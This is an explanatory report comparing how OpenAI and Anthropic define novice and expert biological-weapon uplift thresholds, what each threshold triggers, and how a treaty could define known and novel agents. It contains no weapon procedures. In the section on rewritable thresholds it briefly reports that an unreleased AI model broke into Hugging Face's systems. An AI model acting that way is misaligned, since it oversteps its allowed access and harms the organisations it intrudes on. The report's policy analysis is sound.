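# Novice uplift and expert uplift as biological weapons thresholds for halting AI training

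## What do novice uplift, expert uplift and a training halt mean?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which name in advance the capabilities that would call for stronger precautions. Every framework that a leading developer had published by July 2025 refers to biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The frameworks commonly separate two dangers, novice uplift and expert uplift. A model provides novice uplift if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make an existing pathogen or toxin. It provides expert uplift if it enables trained, well-resourced people to make new or enhanced agents that they could not otherwise make. A model capable of the first has reached the novice tier, and a model capable of the second has reached the expert tier.

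Governments that wanted to halt the training of more capable AI by agreement could start the halt at either novice uplift or expert uplift. The choice matters because a model may reach one well before the other, and the two require different evidence. It also depends on a few terms that are less straightforward than they sound, especially "uplift".

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with a stated set of other tools, called the baseline. A chatbot that recites a textbook to someone who already owns it gives no uplift, even if the text is alarming.

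Experimenters compare groups because nobody can do the same project twice with a fresh mind. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes an ideal experiment in which determined, reasonably talented people with no deep expertise try to make and release a particular weapon. They get moderate amounts of time and money, basic equipment, search engines, textbooks and the model, while a control group gets everything except the model. Running this experiment would be unacceptable, so real studies use harmless tasks instead, such as laboratory work on a safe stand-in or writing a plan on paper. Anthropic, for instance, gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the results.

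Even if such an experiment produced clean success rates, the uplift could be stated as a ratio or as a difference, and the two measures can give conflicting results. In a hypothetical example, a novice succeeds 1% of the time with baseline tools and 3% with the model, while an expert goes from 20% to 30%.

- As a ratio, the novice's chance has tripled (3 ÷ 1), while the expert's has grown by half (30 ÷ 20 = 1.5). Novice uplift looks twice as large.
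- As a difference, the novice has gained 2 percentage points and the expert 10. Expert uplift looks five times as large.

Over a thousand attempts by each group, the model adds 20 successes among novices and 100 among experts. The added totals would be equal only if novices made five times as many attempts as experts. That seems quite possible, given how many more novices there are, but neither the ratio nor the difference reflects how many attempts each group makes.

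Ratios can also mislead when the starting chance of success is very low or very high. Moving someone from one chance in a million to one in a hundred thousand is a tenfold uplift that hardly matters, and an expert who already succeeds 60% of the time cannot triple that rate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that states and similarly resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, yet a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users, which seems right. A treaty with a single uplift number would not do this.

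### The four parts of an uplift threshold

An uplift threshold must specify who receives the help, which biological agent is involved, what baseline to compare against, and how much improvement over that baseline counts. If it leaves any of these undefined, two honest evaluators can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

"Novice" covers a wide range of people. The Carnegie Endowment pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant experience. A different budget or level of education may change the result. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners do, because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Specialists in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If so, a model could save experts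 a great deal of time without enabling them to make anything they could not make without it, and it would then fall short of the expert tier.

A known agent is a pathogen or toxin that exists or has existed and that scientists have described. A novel agent has no close natural or historical precedent. Enhanced versions of known pathogens do not fit clearly into either category, and frameworks classify them differently.

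How much uplift a model shows depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft uses whatever is available at the time of testing. The Forum is an industry body whose members include both companies. Suppose the threshold is 3 percentage points of uplift for novices, who succeed 1% of the time with 2021 tools, and each new model adds one point to what its predecessor allowed. The third model reaches the threshold if the baseline stays at 2021 tools. If the baseline includes the previous model, each model adds only one point and none ever reaches the threshold, even once novices succeed half the time. The Forum calls this "risk creep". Worse, a careless developer who releases a dangerous model raises the moving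 baseline for everybody, so the next dangerous model shows less uplift.

A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Forum objects that it could handicap careful developers while others continue with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. It also gets harder each year to find a control group that works as people did in 2021, because ordinary search engines now include AI answers. For a halt, these problems seem less serious than those of a moving baseline, which could make the halt harder to trigger as models improve.

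The amount of uplift is the vaguest part. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that its members' thresholds all use a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and concedes that developers must judge what the word means. The Carnegie Endowment gives a number, a better than 10% chance of success with the model's advice, but this is a success rate, not the gain from using the model. In the invented example above, the expert exceeds 10% without the model, while the novice stays well below 10% even though the model triples their chances. A usable threshold probably needs both a minimum success rate with the model and a minimum gain over the control group. The Carnegie Endowment's ideal experiment would measure both.

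### Two tiers in a grid of four

Crossing the first two parts, the person and the agent, gives four combinations.

| | Known agent | Novel agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | The novice tier | No tier of its own: the worst agents come within reach of many people |
| **Expert** | No tier of its own, or a low one: trained people make existing agents faster or more reliably | The expert tier |

The two tiers fill one diagonal. (Real wordings are messier. Amazon's novice threshold, for one, doesn't specify whether the weapon is known or novel, so it arguably covers the whole top row.)

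Experts working with known agents get little attention. According to the Forum's brief, Microsoft places "some assistance" to an expert with a known threat at its Medium level, below the levels for novices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, puts minor uplift to experts in the lowest of three tiers. Yet much of the history of biological weapons involves experts working with known agents. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) reviews past programmes that a language model might have helped. The lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons, held a doctorate in virology. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a microbiologist who specialised in food production. Iraq had a state programme. All of them worked with known agents, and none was a novice in the ordinary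 sense, although one could argue that a virologist who handles bacteria is a novice at that task.

So a model could give real help to the next such group without crossing either tier. The gap may be narrower in practice than the definitions suggest, since a model good enough to guide a novice through the whole process would presumably help a trained person as well. But a model whose answers need an expert to interpret them could help the virologist for some time before it helped a beginner.

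A novice with a novel agent is the worst of the four cases. A separate trigger for it would add little, because a model that could take a beginner to a new pathogen would almost certainly have reached both tiers already. OpenAI comes closest to covering this case. Its upper threshold also includes a model that, once connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention, so the user's training would hardly matter.

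### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink's June 2023 paper distinguished two kinds of AI tool. Large language models learn from text and are dangerous mainly because they widen access. They explain scattered knowledge to people who lack it, help them plan, and troubleshoot when an experiment fails. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help design proteins or, eventually, whole organisms. The main danger is that they could raise what Sandbrink calls the ceiling of harm, the worst that a capable actor could do. Some biologists have hypothesised that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing often, which design tools might let someone overcome. These tools might also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to states that had seen little military use in them.

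Sandbrink also drew this as a two-by-two grid, with and without each kind of tool. Where both are present, more people can reach the higher ceiling. He called most of these risks speculative.

The novice tier comes fairly directly from the worry about access, and the expert tier from the worry about the ceiling. But Sandbrink was sorting tools, while the tiers sort people and agents. Sorting by people and agents has held up better because the tools have begun to merge. Sandbrink expected this, writing that language models trained further on biological data could become the most powerful design tools. By 2026, Chan and colleagues could cite a case in which Claude, a general-purpose language model, designed new protein binders on its own that then worked in laboratory tests. An agreement that monitored only specialised design tools for signs of a rising ceiling would now overlook general-purpose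 models.

### Triggers and responses

A threshold doesn't stop anything unless someone attaches a duty to it. The threshold is the condition that triggers the duty, and either can be changed without changing the other.

The usual way to link a capability threshold to a training halt is an if-then commitment. In the Carnegie Endowment's formulation, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. Its worked example uses a trigger close to the novice tier, a model that can advise a malicious non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice out of it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that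 can't meet these conditions should not deploy or even keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the capability next year can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive, since the second group expects to have to do only some testing.

What can go in the "if"? The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four types of threshold.

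- A compute threshold counts the computing power that goes into training. It is easy to measure, but it tracks danger loosely, and better algorithms keep loosening the link.
- A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. This is the most direct measure and the hardest to use, because AI has no comparable record of accidents to estimate from.
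- A capability threshold names something the model can do. Most frameworks use this type, as a compromise between the other two.
- An outcome-based threshold starts from an intolerable result and asks whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads there.

The novice and expert tiers are mostly capability thresholds. A government can check a compute threshold before a training run starts, but it can test for a capability only once a model is at least partly trained. By the time anyone finds that a model has reached either tier, the dangerous model already exists. The Carnegie Endowment therefore proposes a buffer, so that the response starts when tests suggest the capability is near.

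The Forum also describes a second test for models that reach the capability threshold, which is whether the risk remaining with safeguards in place is low enough to continue deploying or training them. A halt could therefore be designed to take effect as soon as a model reaches the tier, or only if the safeguards then prove inadequate.

### A training halt and a limit on release

The most important distinction among responses to a crossed threshold is between a training halt and a release limit. A training halt stops the development of more capable models. A release limit restricts who can use a finished model and how, for instance through classifiers that block dangerous answers, vetted access, or a ban on publishing the model's parameters.

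A training halt and a release limit can't substitute for each other. Someone could still steal or misuse the model that triggered a halt, and a developer under a release limit could still train a stronger model privately.

AI companies have recently both paused training and held back a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) mentions pausing internal training and, separately, holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that later that month Anthropic delayed the initial training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. Each company acted on its own and can reverse its decisions, and neither tied them to a biological threshold. In the essay that announced the delay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.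 He also asked for rules "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety. That wording leaves open whether training or only deployment would be blocked, which an international agreement would have to settle.

OpenAI has since proposed restricting training. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before advancing past each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The proposal is therefore an if-then commitment whose condition is general ability rather than a capability tied to a particular weapon.

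For biology, existing practice pairs the lower tier with the milder response. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before external release when a model reaches the novice tier. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" only at the upper threshold, and only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The definitions of the tiers don't require this pairing, and a treaty could reverse it, but the treaty would then be using the novice threshold for a purpose its drafters did not intend. The Forum's members agree on that threshold more fully than on any other. The Forum notes that information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and materials, and it recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment and safeguards.

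## How do AI companies define the two tiers, and what does each tier trigger?

OpenAI and Anthropic each define a novice tier and an expert tier for biology. Their novice tiers are very similar, and both trigger safeguards while training continues. Their expert tiers differ considerably. OpenAI has kept the same wording since April 2025, and its tier triggers a halt to training. Anthropic has used three wordings since March 2025, and the current one does not trigger a halt.

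### OpenAI's High threshold

A model reaches High, OpenAI's novice tier, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this assistance against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This comparison is fairly demanding because, on a strict reading, it excludes help that only saves a novice three weeks of searching for material they could have found in 2021 with enough patience.

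A novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". This excludes complete beginners but sets no limit on money, time or the number of people working together. The term therefore covers both a student working alone in a garage and a group of five biology graduates with a rented laboratory.

OpenAI doesn't define "known". It describes the danger as more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups using "known reference-class threats", but doesn't list them. The threshold covers only making the agent, so a model would meet it even if the novice didn't know how to spread the agent.

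OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum death toll in its definition of High, but it covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's companion document for regulators, repeats the High wording as its Tier 2 but covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model that helped novices make a toxin capable of killing 200 people would arguably reach Tier 2 but fall outside the Preparedness Framework.

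The companion document also gives examples, which make the tiers look hard to tell apart. Tier 2 includes information that is close to what a specialist would give in person, hard for an outsider to get from the open internet or manuals, and good enough for successful troubleshooting. But the lowest tier includes step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures. An evaluator would have to decide when help with common failures becomes successful troubleshooting, which is a matter of degree.

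### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". It also reaches Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

For the expert route, OpenAI's example is a threat comparable to a novel Class A agent, a label from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that OpenAI takes to mean high mortality and easy transmission. The threat has to be both new and highly dangerous, so a better way of making an old pathogen would not qualify, and neither would a new but mild pathogen. OpenAI warns that spreading the ability to create such threats could cause millions of deaths, and that society would have few defences.

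This wording is less specific than the wording for High. OpenAI doesn't define "expert", which could mean a recent PhD or the head of a national laboratory, and it gives no baseline for the expert. A general rule partly supplies one, since OpenAI tracks a danger only if existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the same outcome at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost. But the rule and the threshold may conflict over cost. Suppose a few experts could already make a new pathogen for $50 million, and a model lowers the cost to $1 million. The general rule would count this as a new danger, but "enable an expert" suggests that the expert could not make the pathogen before, so the model might not reach Critical.

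The autonomous route covers known agents as well as novel ones. It includes regulated threats, which governments already control, so a model running a robotic laboratory could reach Critical by making a long-studied pathogen. OpenAI describes Critical in general as a qualitatively new threat "with no ready precedent", which fits if the novelty is that a machine does the work alone. However, the harm that OpenAI lists for Critical in biology concerns only novel threats, and OpenAI gives no separate reason for treating automated production of known ones as seriously. The likely reason is that an attacker would no longer need laboratory skill.

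"Without human intervention" is a strict condition. If an untrained helper has to carry samples between machines, the model arguably stays below Critical, although the danger is nearly the same. The autonomous route also depends on what equipment exists, so an unchanged model could cross the threshold a year after its release because somebody built a better automated laboratory.

If a treaty used Critical as its expert tier, a known pathogen could therefore trigger that tier. Drafters who wanted the tier to cover only novel agents would have to leave out the autonomous route or limit that route to novel threats.

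### Anthropic's novice tier

Anthropic calls its novice threshold for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its expert threshold CB-2. Under version 3.4 of the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

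The threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also covered radiological and nuclear weapons and didn't require that the damage be catastrophic. Anthropic narrowed it in both respects in February 2026 but didn't change the description of the user.

CB-1 and High are similar, but a model could reach one without the other. A model that taught a novice to make a pathogen but not to spread it would reach High but probably not CB-1, which includes deployment. A model that helped a novice steal or buy a finished weapon and use it could reach CB-1 but not High, which covers only creation. Anthropic also doesn't state a baseline for judging whether a model helps "significantly" under CB-1.

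### Three versions of Anthropic's expert tier

Anthropic added its expert tier in March 2025, as a threshold for models that could substantially uplift weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes (Anthropic, 2026). The full wording, in version 2.2, gives three examples: designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically lowering technical barriers. Only the first requires a new agent. A model that helped a state make a known agent much faster would also have crossed it, so the threshold covered the whole expert row of the grid.

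Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) replaced this wording. The new threshold covered threat actors in general, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and no longer mentioned state programmes. Its heading referred to novel weapons, but its definition did not mention novelty. The definition required potential damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Presumably few known agents could do that much damage, so the severity requirement more or less served as a novelty requirement.

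Three months later, in version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold again. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons.

- The user is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people.
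- With the model, the team can do all the work from designing and testing the agent to spreading it.
- The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapon could cause harm comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19.

Anthropic explains the change only briefly, saying that the new wording better tracks "the threat model of concern". Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026 and apparently the latest, keeps that wording.

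The February threshold covered only weapons far worse than COVID-19, while the May threshold includes weapons about as bad. But the model now has to replace a world-leading specialist across the whole project, whereas in February it only had to significantly help an expert-backed team.

Each threshold covers some models that the other does not. If a model halved the time that a team with a leading specialist needs to make something far deadlier than COVID-19, it would cross the February threshold, because the help is significant. It would not cross the May threshold, because the team did not need to recruit anyone. A model that let a team of recent PhDs make a new agent about as harmful as COVID-19, without any specialist, would cross the May threshold but not the February one, because the agent would not be severe enough.

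For models in the near future, the higher expertise bar probably matters more than the lower severity bar, because a model is likely to be a useful assistant to specialists well before it can replace one. If so, the May revision made the threshold harder to reach overall.

The revision also changed which users matter most. Anthropic wrote the original threshold for users such as state weapons programmes, which can often employ their own specialists. Under the new wording, a programme that already has a specialist gains little that counts towards CB-2. The new wording also rests on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier. If a lack of equipment, materials or hands-on practice holds teams back more, a team could still fail even with a model that matches the specialist's knowledge. The requirement that the team can complete the whole project partly guards against this, but it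 also makes the threshold hard to test safely.

The 2023 baseline is an improvement, because neither earlier wording specified a baseline. It is two years later than OpenAI's baseline for High, and the control group would have access to the chatbots of 2023. This probably makes little difference for CB-2, since those chatbots could hardly have replaced a world-leading specialist.

### The wordings compared

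| Threshold | Actor | Agent | Stated baseline | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, from the framework as a whole | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external release |
| OpenAI, Critical, expert route | An expert, undefined | Novel threat | None | Comparable to a Class A agent | Halt until safeguards are specified |
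| OpenAI, Critical, autonomous route | The model, working alone | Regulated or novel biological threat | None | None of its own | Halt until safeguards are specified |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Non-novel chemical or biological weapon | None | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve current protections |
| Anthropic, expert tier, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | None | None | Stronger safeguards, to be described before training or deployment |
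| Anthropic, expert tier, February 2026 | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams | Novel weapon, in the heading only | None | Far beyond COVID-19 | Current protections, applied to more uses |
| Anthropic, CB-2, since May 2026 | Well-resourced team without a leading specialist | Novel weapon | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 | Current protections, applied to more uses |

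Other companies divide the danger differently. Microsoft's baseline moves, and Amazon doesn't say whether the weapon is known or novel, so their thresholds would be hard to match with High or CB-1. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels to mark the points at which a model could pose a severe risk. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed these levels to the threats that need the most rigorous treatment, and says it applies some mitigations before a model reaches them. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, another kind of threshold, in certain domains. Treaty drafters therefore can't assume that every company has exactly two tiers, or that one company's upper tier matches another's.

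### Responses to novice uplift

OpenAI can keep training a model that reaches the High threshold, but it must protect the model against theft during development and have misuse safeguards in place before release. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the general direction of the misuse safeguards is good but that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

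The same commentary regards biological misuse as relatively low-stakes when users can reach a model only through its developer's servers. Small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. If that is right, a release limit is a sensible response to High. The argument seems weaker for a contagious agent, because the first successful misuse could be large-scale. It also fails once someone has stolen the model.

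Anthropic responds to CB-1 in much the same way. It promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a package of safeguards. These include classifiers that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security controls.

Anthropic also recommends an industry-wide standard: a developer should be able to make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

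### Responses to expert uplift

The halt on "further development" at Critical lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this lets development resume as soon as OpenAI has written the standard down. OpenAI also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whatever its release plans, so it presumably has to put them in place too. If it did both in advance, development might not have to stop at all.

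It is also unclear what has to stop. "Further development" could mean only work on the model that reached Critical, which would leave OpenAI free to train a stronger one. OpenAI's own leaders decide whether to halt, and no outside body can start or prolong a halt. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

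OpenAI applies the same halt to its Critical tier in cybersecurity, which a model has already reached. *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 OpenAI post, names Astra as the company's first Critical model and describes stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had paused some training in the preceding weeks, but it announced the finding together with a plan to release the model. OpenAI could also release a model that reached Critical in biology if the safeguards were ready.

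OpenAI's document for regulators is milder still. Its Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording, but the response is a limit on deployment. If the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve further development and internal use. The halt therefore seems to depend on the voluntary Preparedness Framework, not on the document OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law.

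Anthropic's response to CB-2 extends its response to CB-1. The company will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, covering the most likely routes to a novel weapon. It will also identify the most worrying threats, draft policy recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers.

Anthropic recommends a considerably stronger standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to get around a model's safeguards reliably, or to cause a catastrophe by stealing or modifying the model. It thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth level of a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation for CB-1 but makes no such prediction for CB-2. It declines to commit to the industry standards unilaterally.

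Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to OpenAI's halt because it also made further work depend on specifying safeguards first. Anthropic had not yet worked out the safeguards for its expert tier, but it promised to describe them before "training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold". The February 2026 rewrite left this condition out of the new expert tier and also dropped a broader pledge to pause.

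Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, but only for "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. Reaching CB-2 without that ability wouldn't commit Anthropic to a delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon, and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and it can't. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

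Of the two companies, only OpenAI ties a halt to a biological threshold, and only to the upper one. Anthropic avoids unilateral commitments because it expects that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This objection is much weaker against an international halt that binds all the leading developers. Anthropic says the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and for countries to harmonise their rules.

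### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

OpenAI may change its halt commitment. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI said that the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. The immediate causes were Astra's hacking ability and an unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither has much to do with biology, but if OpenAI changes its response to the Critical tier in cybersecurity, it could easily make the same change in biology, since the halt wording is nearly identical in both fields.

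OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the Preparedness Framework so far. It was still applying the framework to Astra in September, and the posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version. The Frontier Governance Framework does not replace it either. When OpenAI (2026) published that document in May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

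Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. A company can reasonably change its own thresholds as evidence improves, but such changes would seriously weaken a treaty that relied on them. If governments had agreed in March 2026 to halt training when any model reached Anthropic's expert tier, Anthropic could have changed the condition for everyone two months later. A treaty would need to define the threshold in its own text and let only the governments that signed it make changes.

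## Where does a known biological agent end and a novel one begin?

Governments that wrote their own thresholds would have to define "known" and "novel", and the companies' wording wouldn't help them much. OpenAI doesn't define "known", and Anthropic's CB-2 doesn't specify how different a novel weapon must be from existing ones. There are four ways to get a dangerous agent, and only the first and last are easy to classify as known or novel.

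- Obtaining an existing agent, from nature, from a laboratory or by making a copy.
- Reconstructing an agent that has disappeared from nature, using its published genetic sequence.
- Enhancing a known agent so that it spreads more easily, does more harm or gets past existing defences.
- Designing an agent that has no close precedent.

Scientists have published work that comes close to each of these, in every case for research or medicine.

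### Five public cases

In 2002 a team at Stony Brook University in New York reported that it had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without a natural sample. Poliovirus still existed in nature, so the team had found another way to obtain an existing agent. The result alarmed people because governments controlled dangerous pathogens largely by restricting access to samples, which wouldn't stop someone who could make a virus from a published sequence. It also suggested that a virus might be made again after it had been eradicated.

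Three years later, US scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. The virus no longer existed in its original form. The scientists wanted to learn why the pandemic had been so severe. In mice, the reconstructed virus was far more lethal than ordinary human influenza. A federal biosecurity advisory board supported publication, but critics worried about a laboratory accident and about others repeating the work now that the sequence was public.

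In 2018, a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, as a possible basis for a safer vaccine. Horsepox had apparently died out in nature and was not known to be a serious danger to people. The work caused alarm almost entirely because horsepox is related to smallpox. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold samples. The horsepox work suggested that a capable team might be able to obtain smallpox without those samples.

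The best-known enhancement studies became public in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but very rarely spread between people. The same advisory board first asked the journals to withhold details. In March 2012 it voted in favor of publishing the revised papers, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other, and both appeared that year.

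The nearest case to design came in September 2025, when researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported working virus genomes that an AI model had generated. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, the team excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. The concern was what a similar model could do if its training data included them.

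Whether the bacteriophages count as novel is disputed. About 5% of the designs worked, and the War on the Rocks article points out that all of these were at least 92% identical to an existing virus. Its author, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, concludes that such models remix known viruses and can't invent new ones from scratch. Yet Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, call what is apparently the same project the first use of generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, goes further, saying that AI "can already design novel biological threats" in a statement that appears in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

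Part of this disagreement is about what "novel" means. Taxonomists usually put two bacteriophages in different species if their genomes are less than 95% identical, so the model's design that is 92% identical to its nearest relative would be a new species, and in that sense novel. But genetic distance is a poor guide to danger. The altered H5N1 viruses caused an international controversy even though they were genetically very close to their parents. The bacteriophages differed more from their relatives but can't infect people.

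### How officials have drawn the line

OpenAI's "Class A" label comes from Category A, the highest-priority group of biological agents on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) list. These agents spread easily or pass from person to person, kill a large share of their victims, might cause panic, and require special preparation. They are anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox, tularemia and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola.

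Every agent on the Category A list is known, so an evaluator can use the list to judge how dangerous a new agent must be, but not how much it must differ from known agents to count as novel. The list is also an ambiguous measure of danger. OpenAI's reading of Category A includes easy transmission, but botulism doesn't pass between people and anthrax hardly ever does. A new toxin as deadly as botulinum could therefore match an agent on the list and still not meet OpenAI's description.

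Category C, two levels down, covers emerging pathogens that someone could engineer for mass spread in the future, according to a summary by Bay County, a local government in Michigan. This official list of priorities therefore puts proven agents above hypothetical ones, which is roughly the reverse of the order in the AI frameworks. The CDC was ranking threats by how urgently the country had to prepare for them, so the order doesn't mean that engineered agents would be milder.

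American rules on research funding are closer to what a treaty would need. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined enhanced pathogens in two steps. A pathogen has pandemic potential if it can probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and would probably cause moderate to severe disease or death. It becomes a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential" if it results from experiments that make it more transmissible, more virulent or better able to overcome existing immunity, enough that it may seriously threaten public health, health systems or national security.

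Under this definition, an experiment that turned a harmless microbe into a pandemic threat would count as enhancement, because the starting material doesn't matter. A pathogen found in nature never counts as enhanced, however dangerous it is. The 2024 policy also distinguished reconstructing eradicated or extinct pathogens from enhancement, giving the smallpox viruses and 1918 influenza as the current examples of such pathogens, but it placed them under the same strict oversight as enhanced ones.

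The government quickly rescinded that policy after introducing it, according to Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff interpreted it. Its replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. The law firm Jones Day (2026) still listed the replacement as current policy in mid-November.

The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research falls under the prohibition if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of doing so. Five of the outcomes are changes to the agent:

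- it does more harm
- it defeats immunity or vaccines
- it resists treatment or escapes detection
- it survives or spreads better
- it infects new hosts or tissues

The sixth outcome is making a host population more susceptible, and the seventh is generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent. To meet the definition, the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". If it is unclear whether a project meets the definition, an independent body reviews it before it receives any funding.

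Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of such experiments, reads the policy as barring both H5N1-type studies and the resurrection of 1918 influenza. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he also welcomes a footnote on mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. These would be about as novel as a living thing could be, but the policy has no separate category for novel agents and lists them under the first outcome, increased harm.

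The American rules also apply at a later stage than an AI threshold would. Researchers may use computers to design novel biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The prohibition applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent. That is a sensible stage for a research funder to intervene, because it can refuse to pay for the laboratory work. A training halt would have to start earlier, when a model becomes able to produce a design that works, and the American definitions provide no way to recognise that point.

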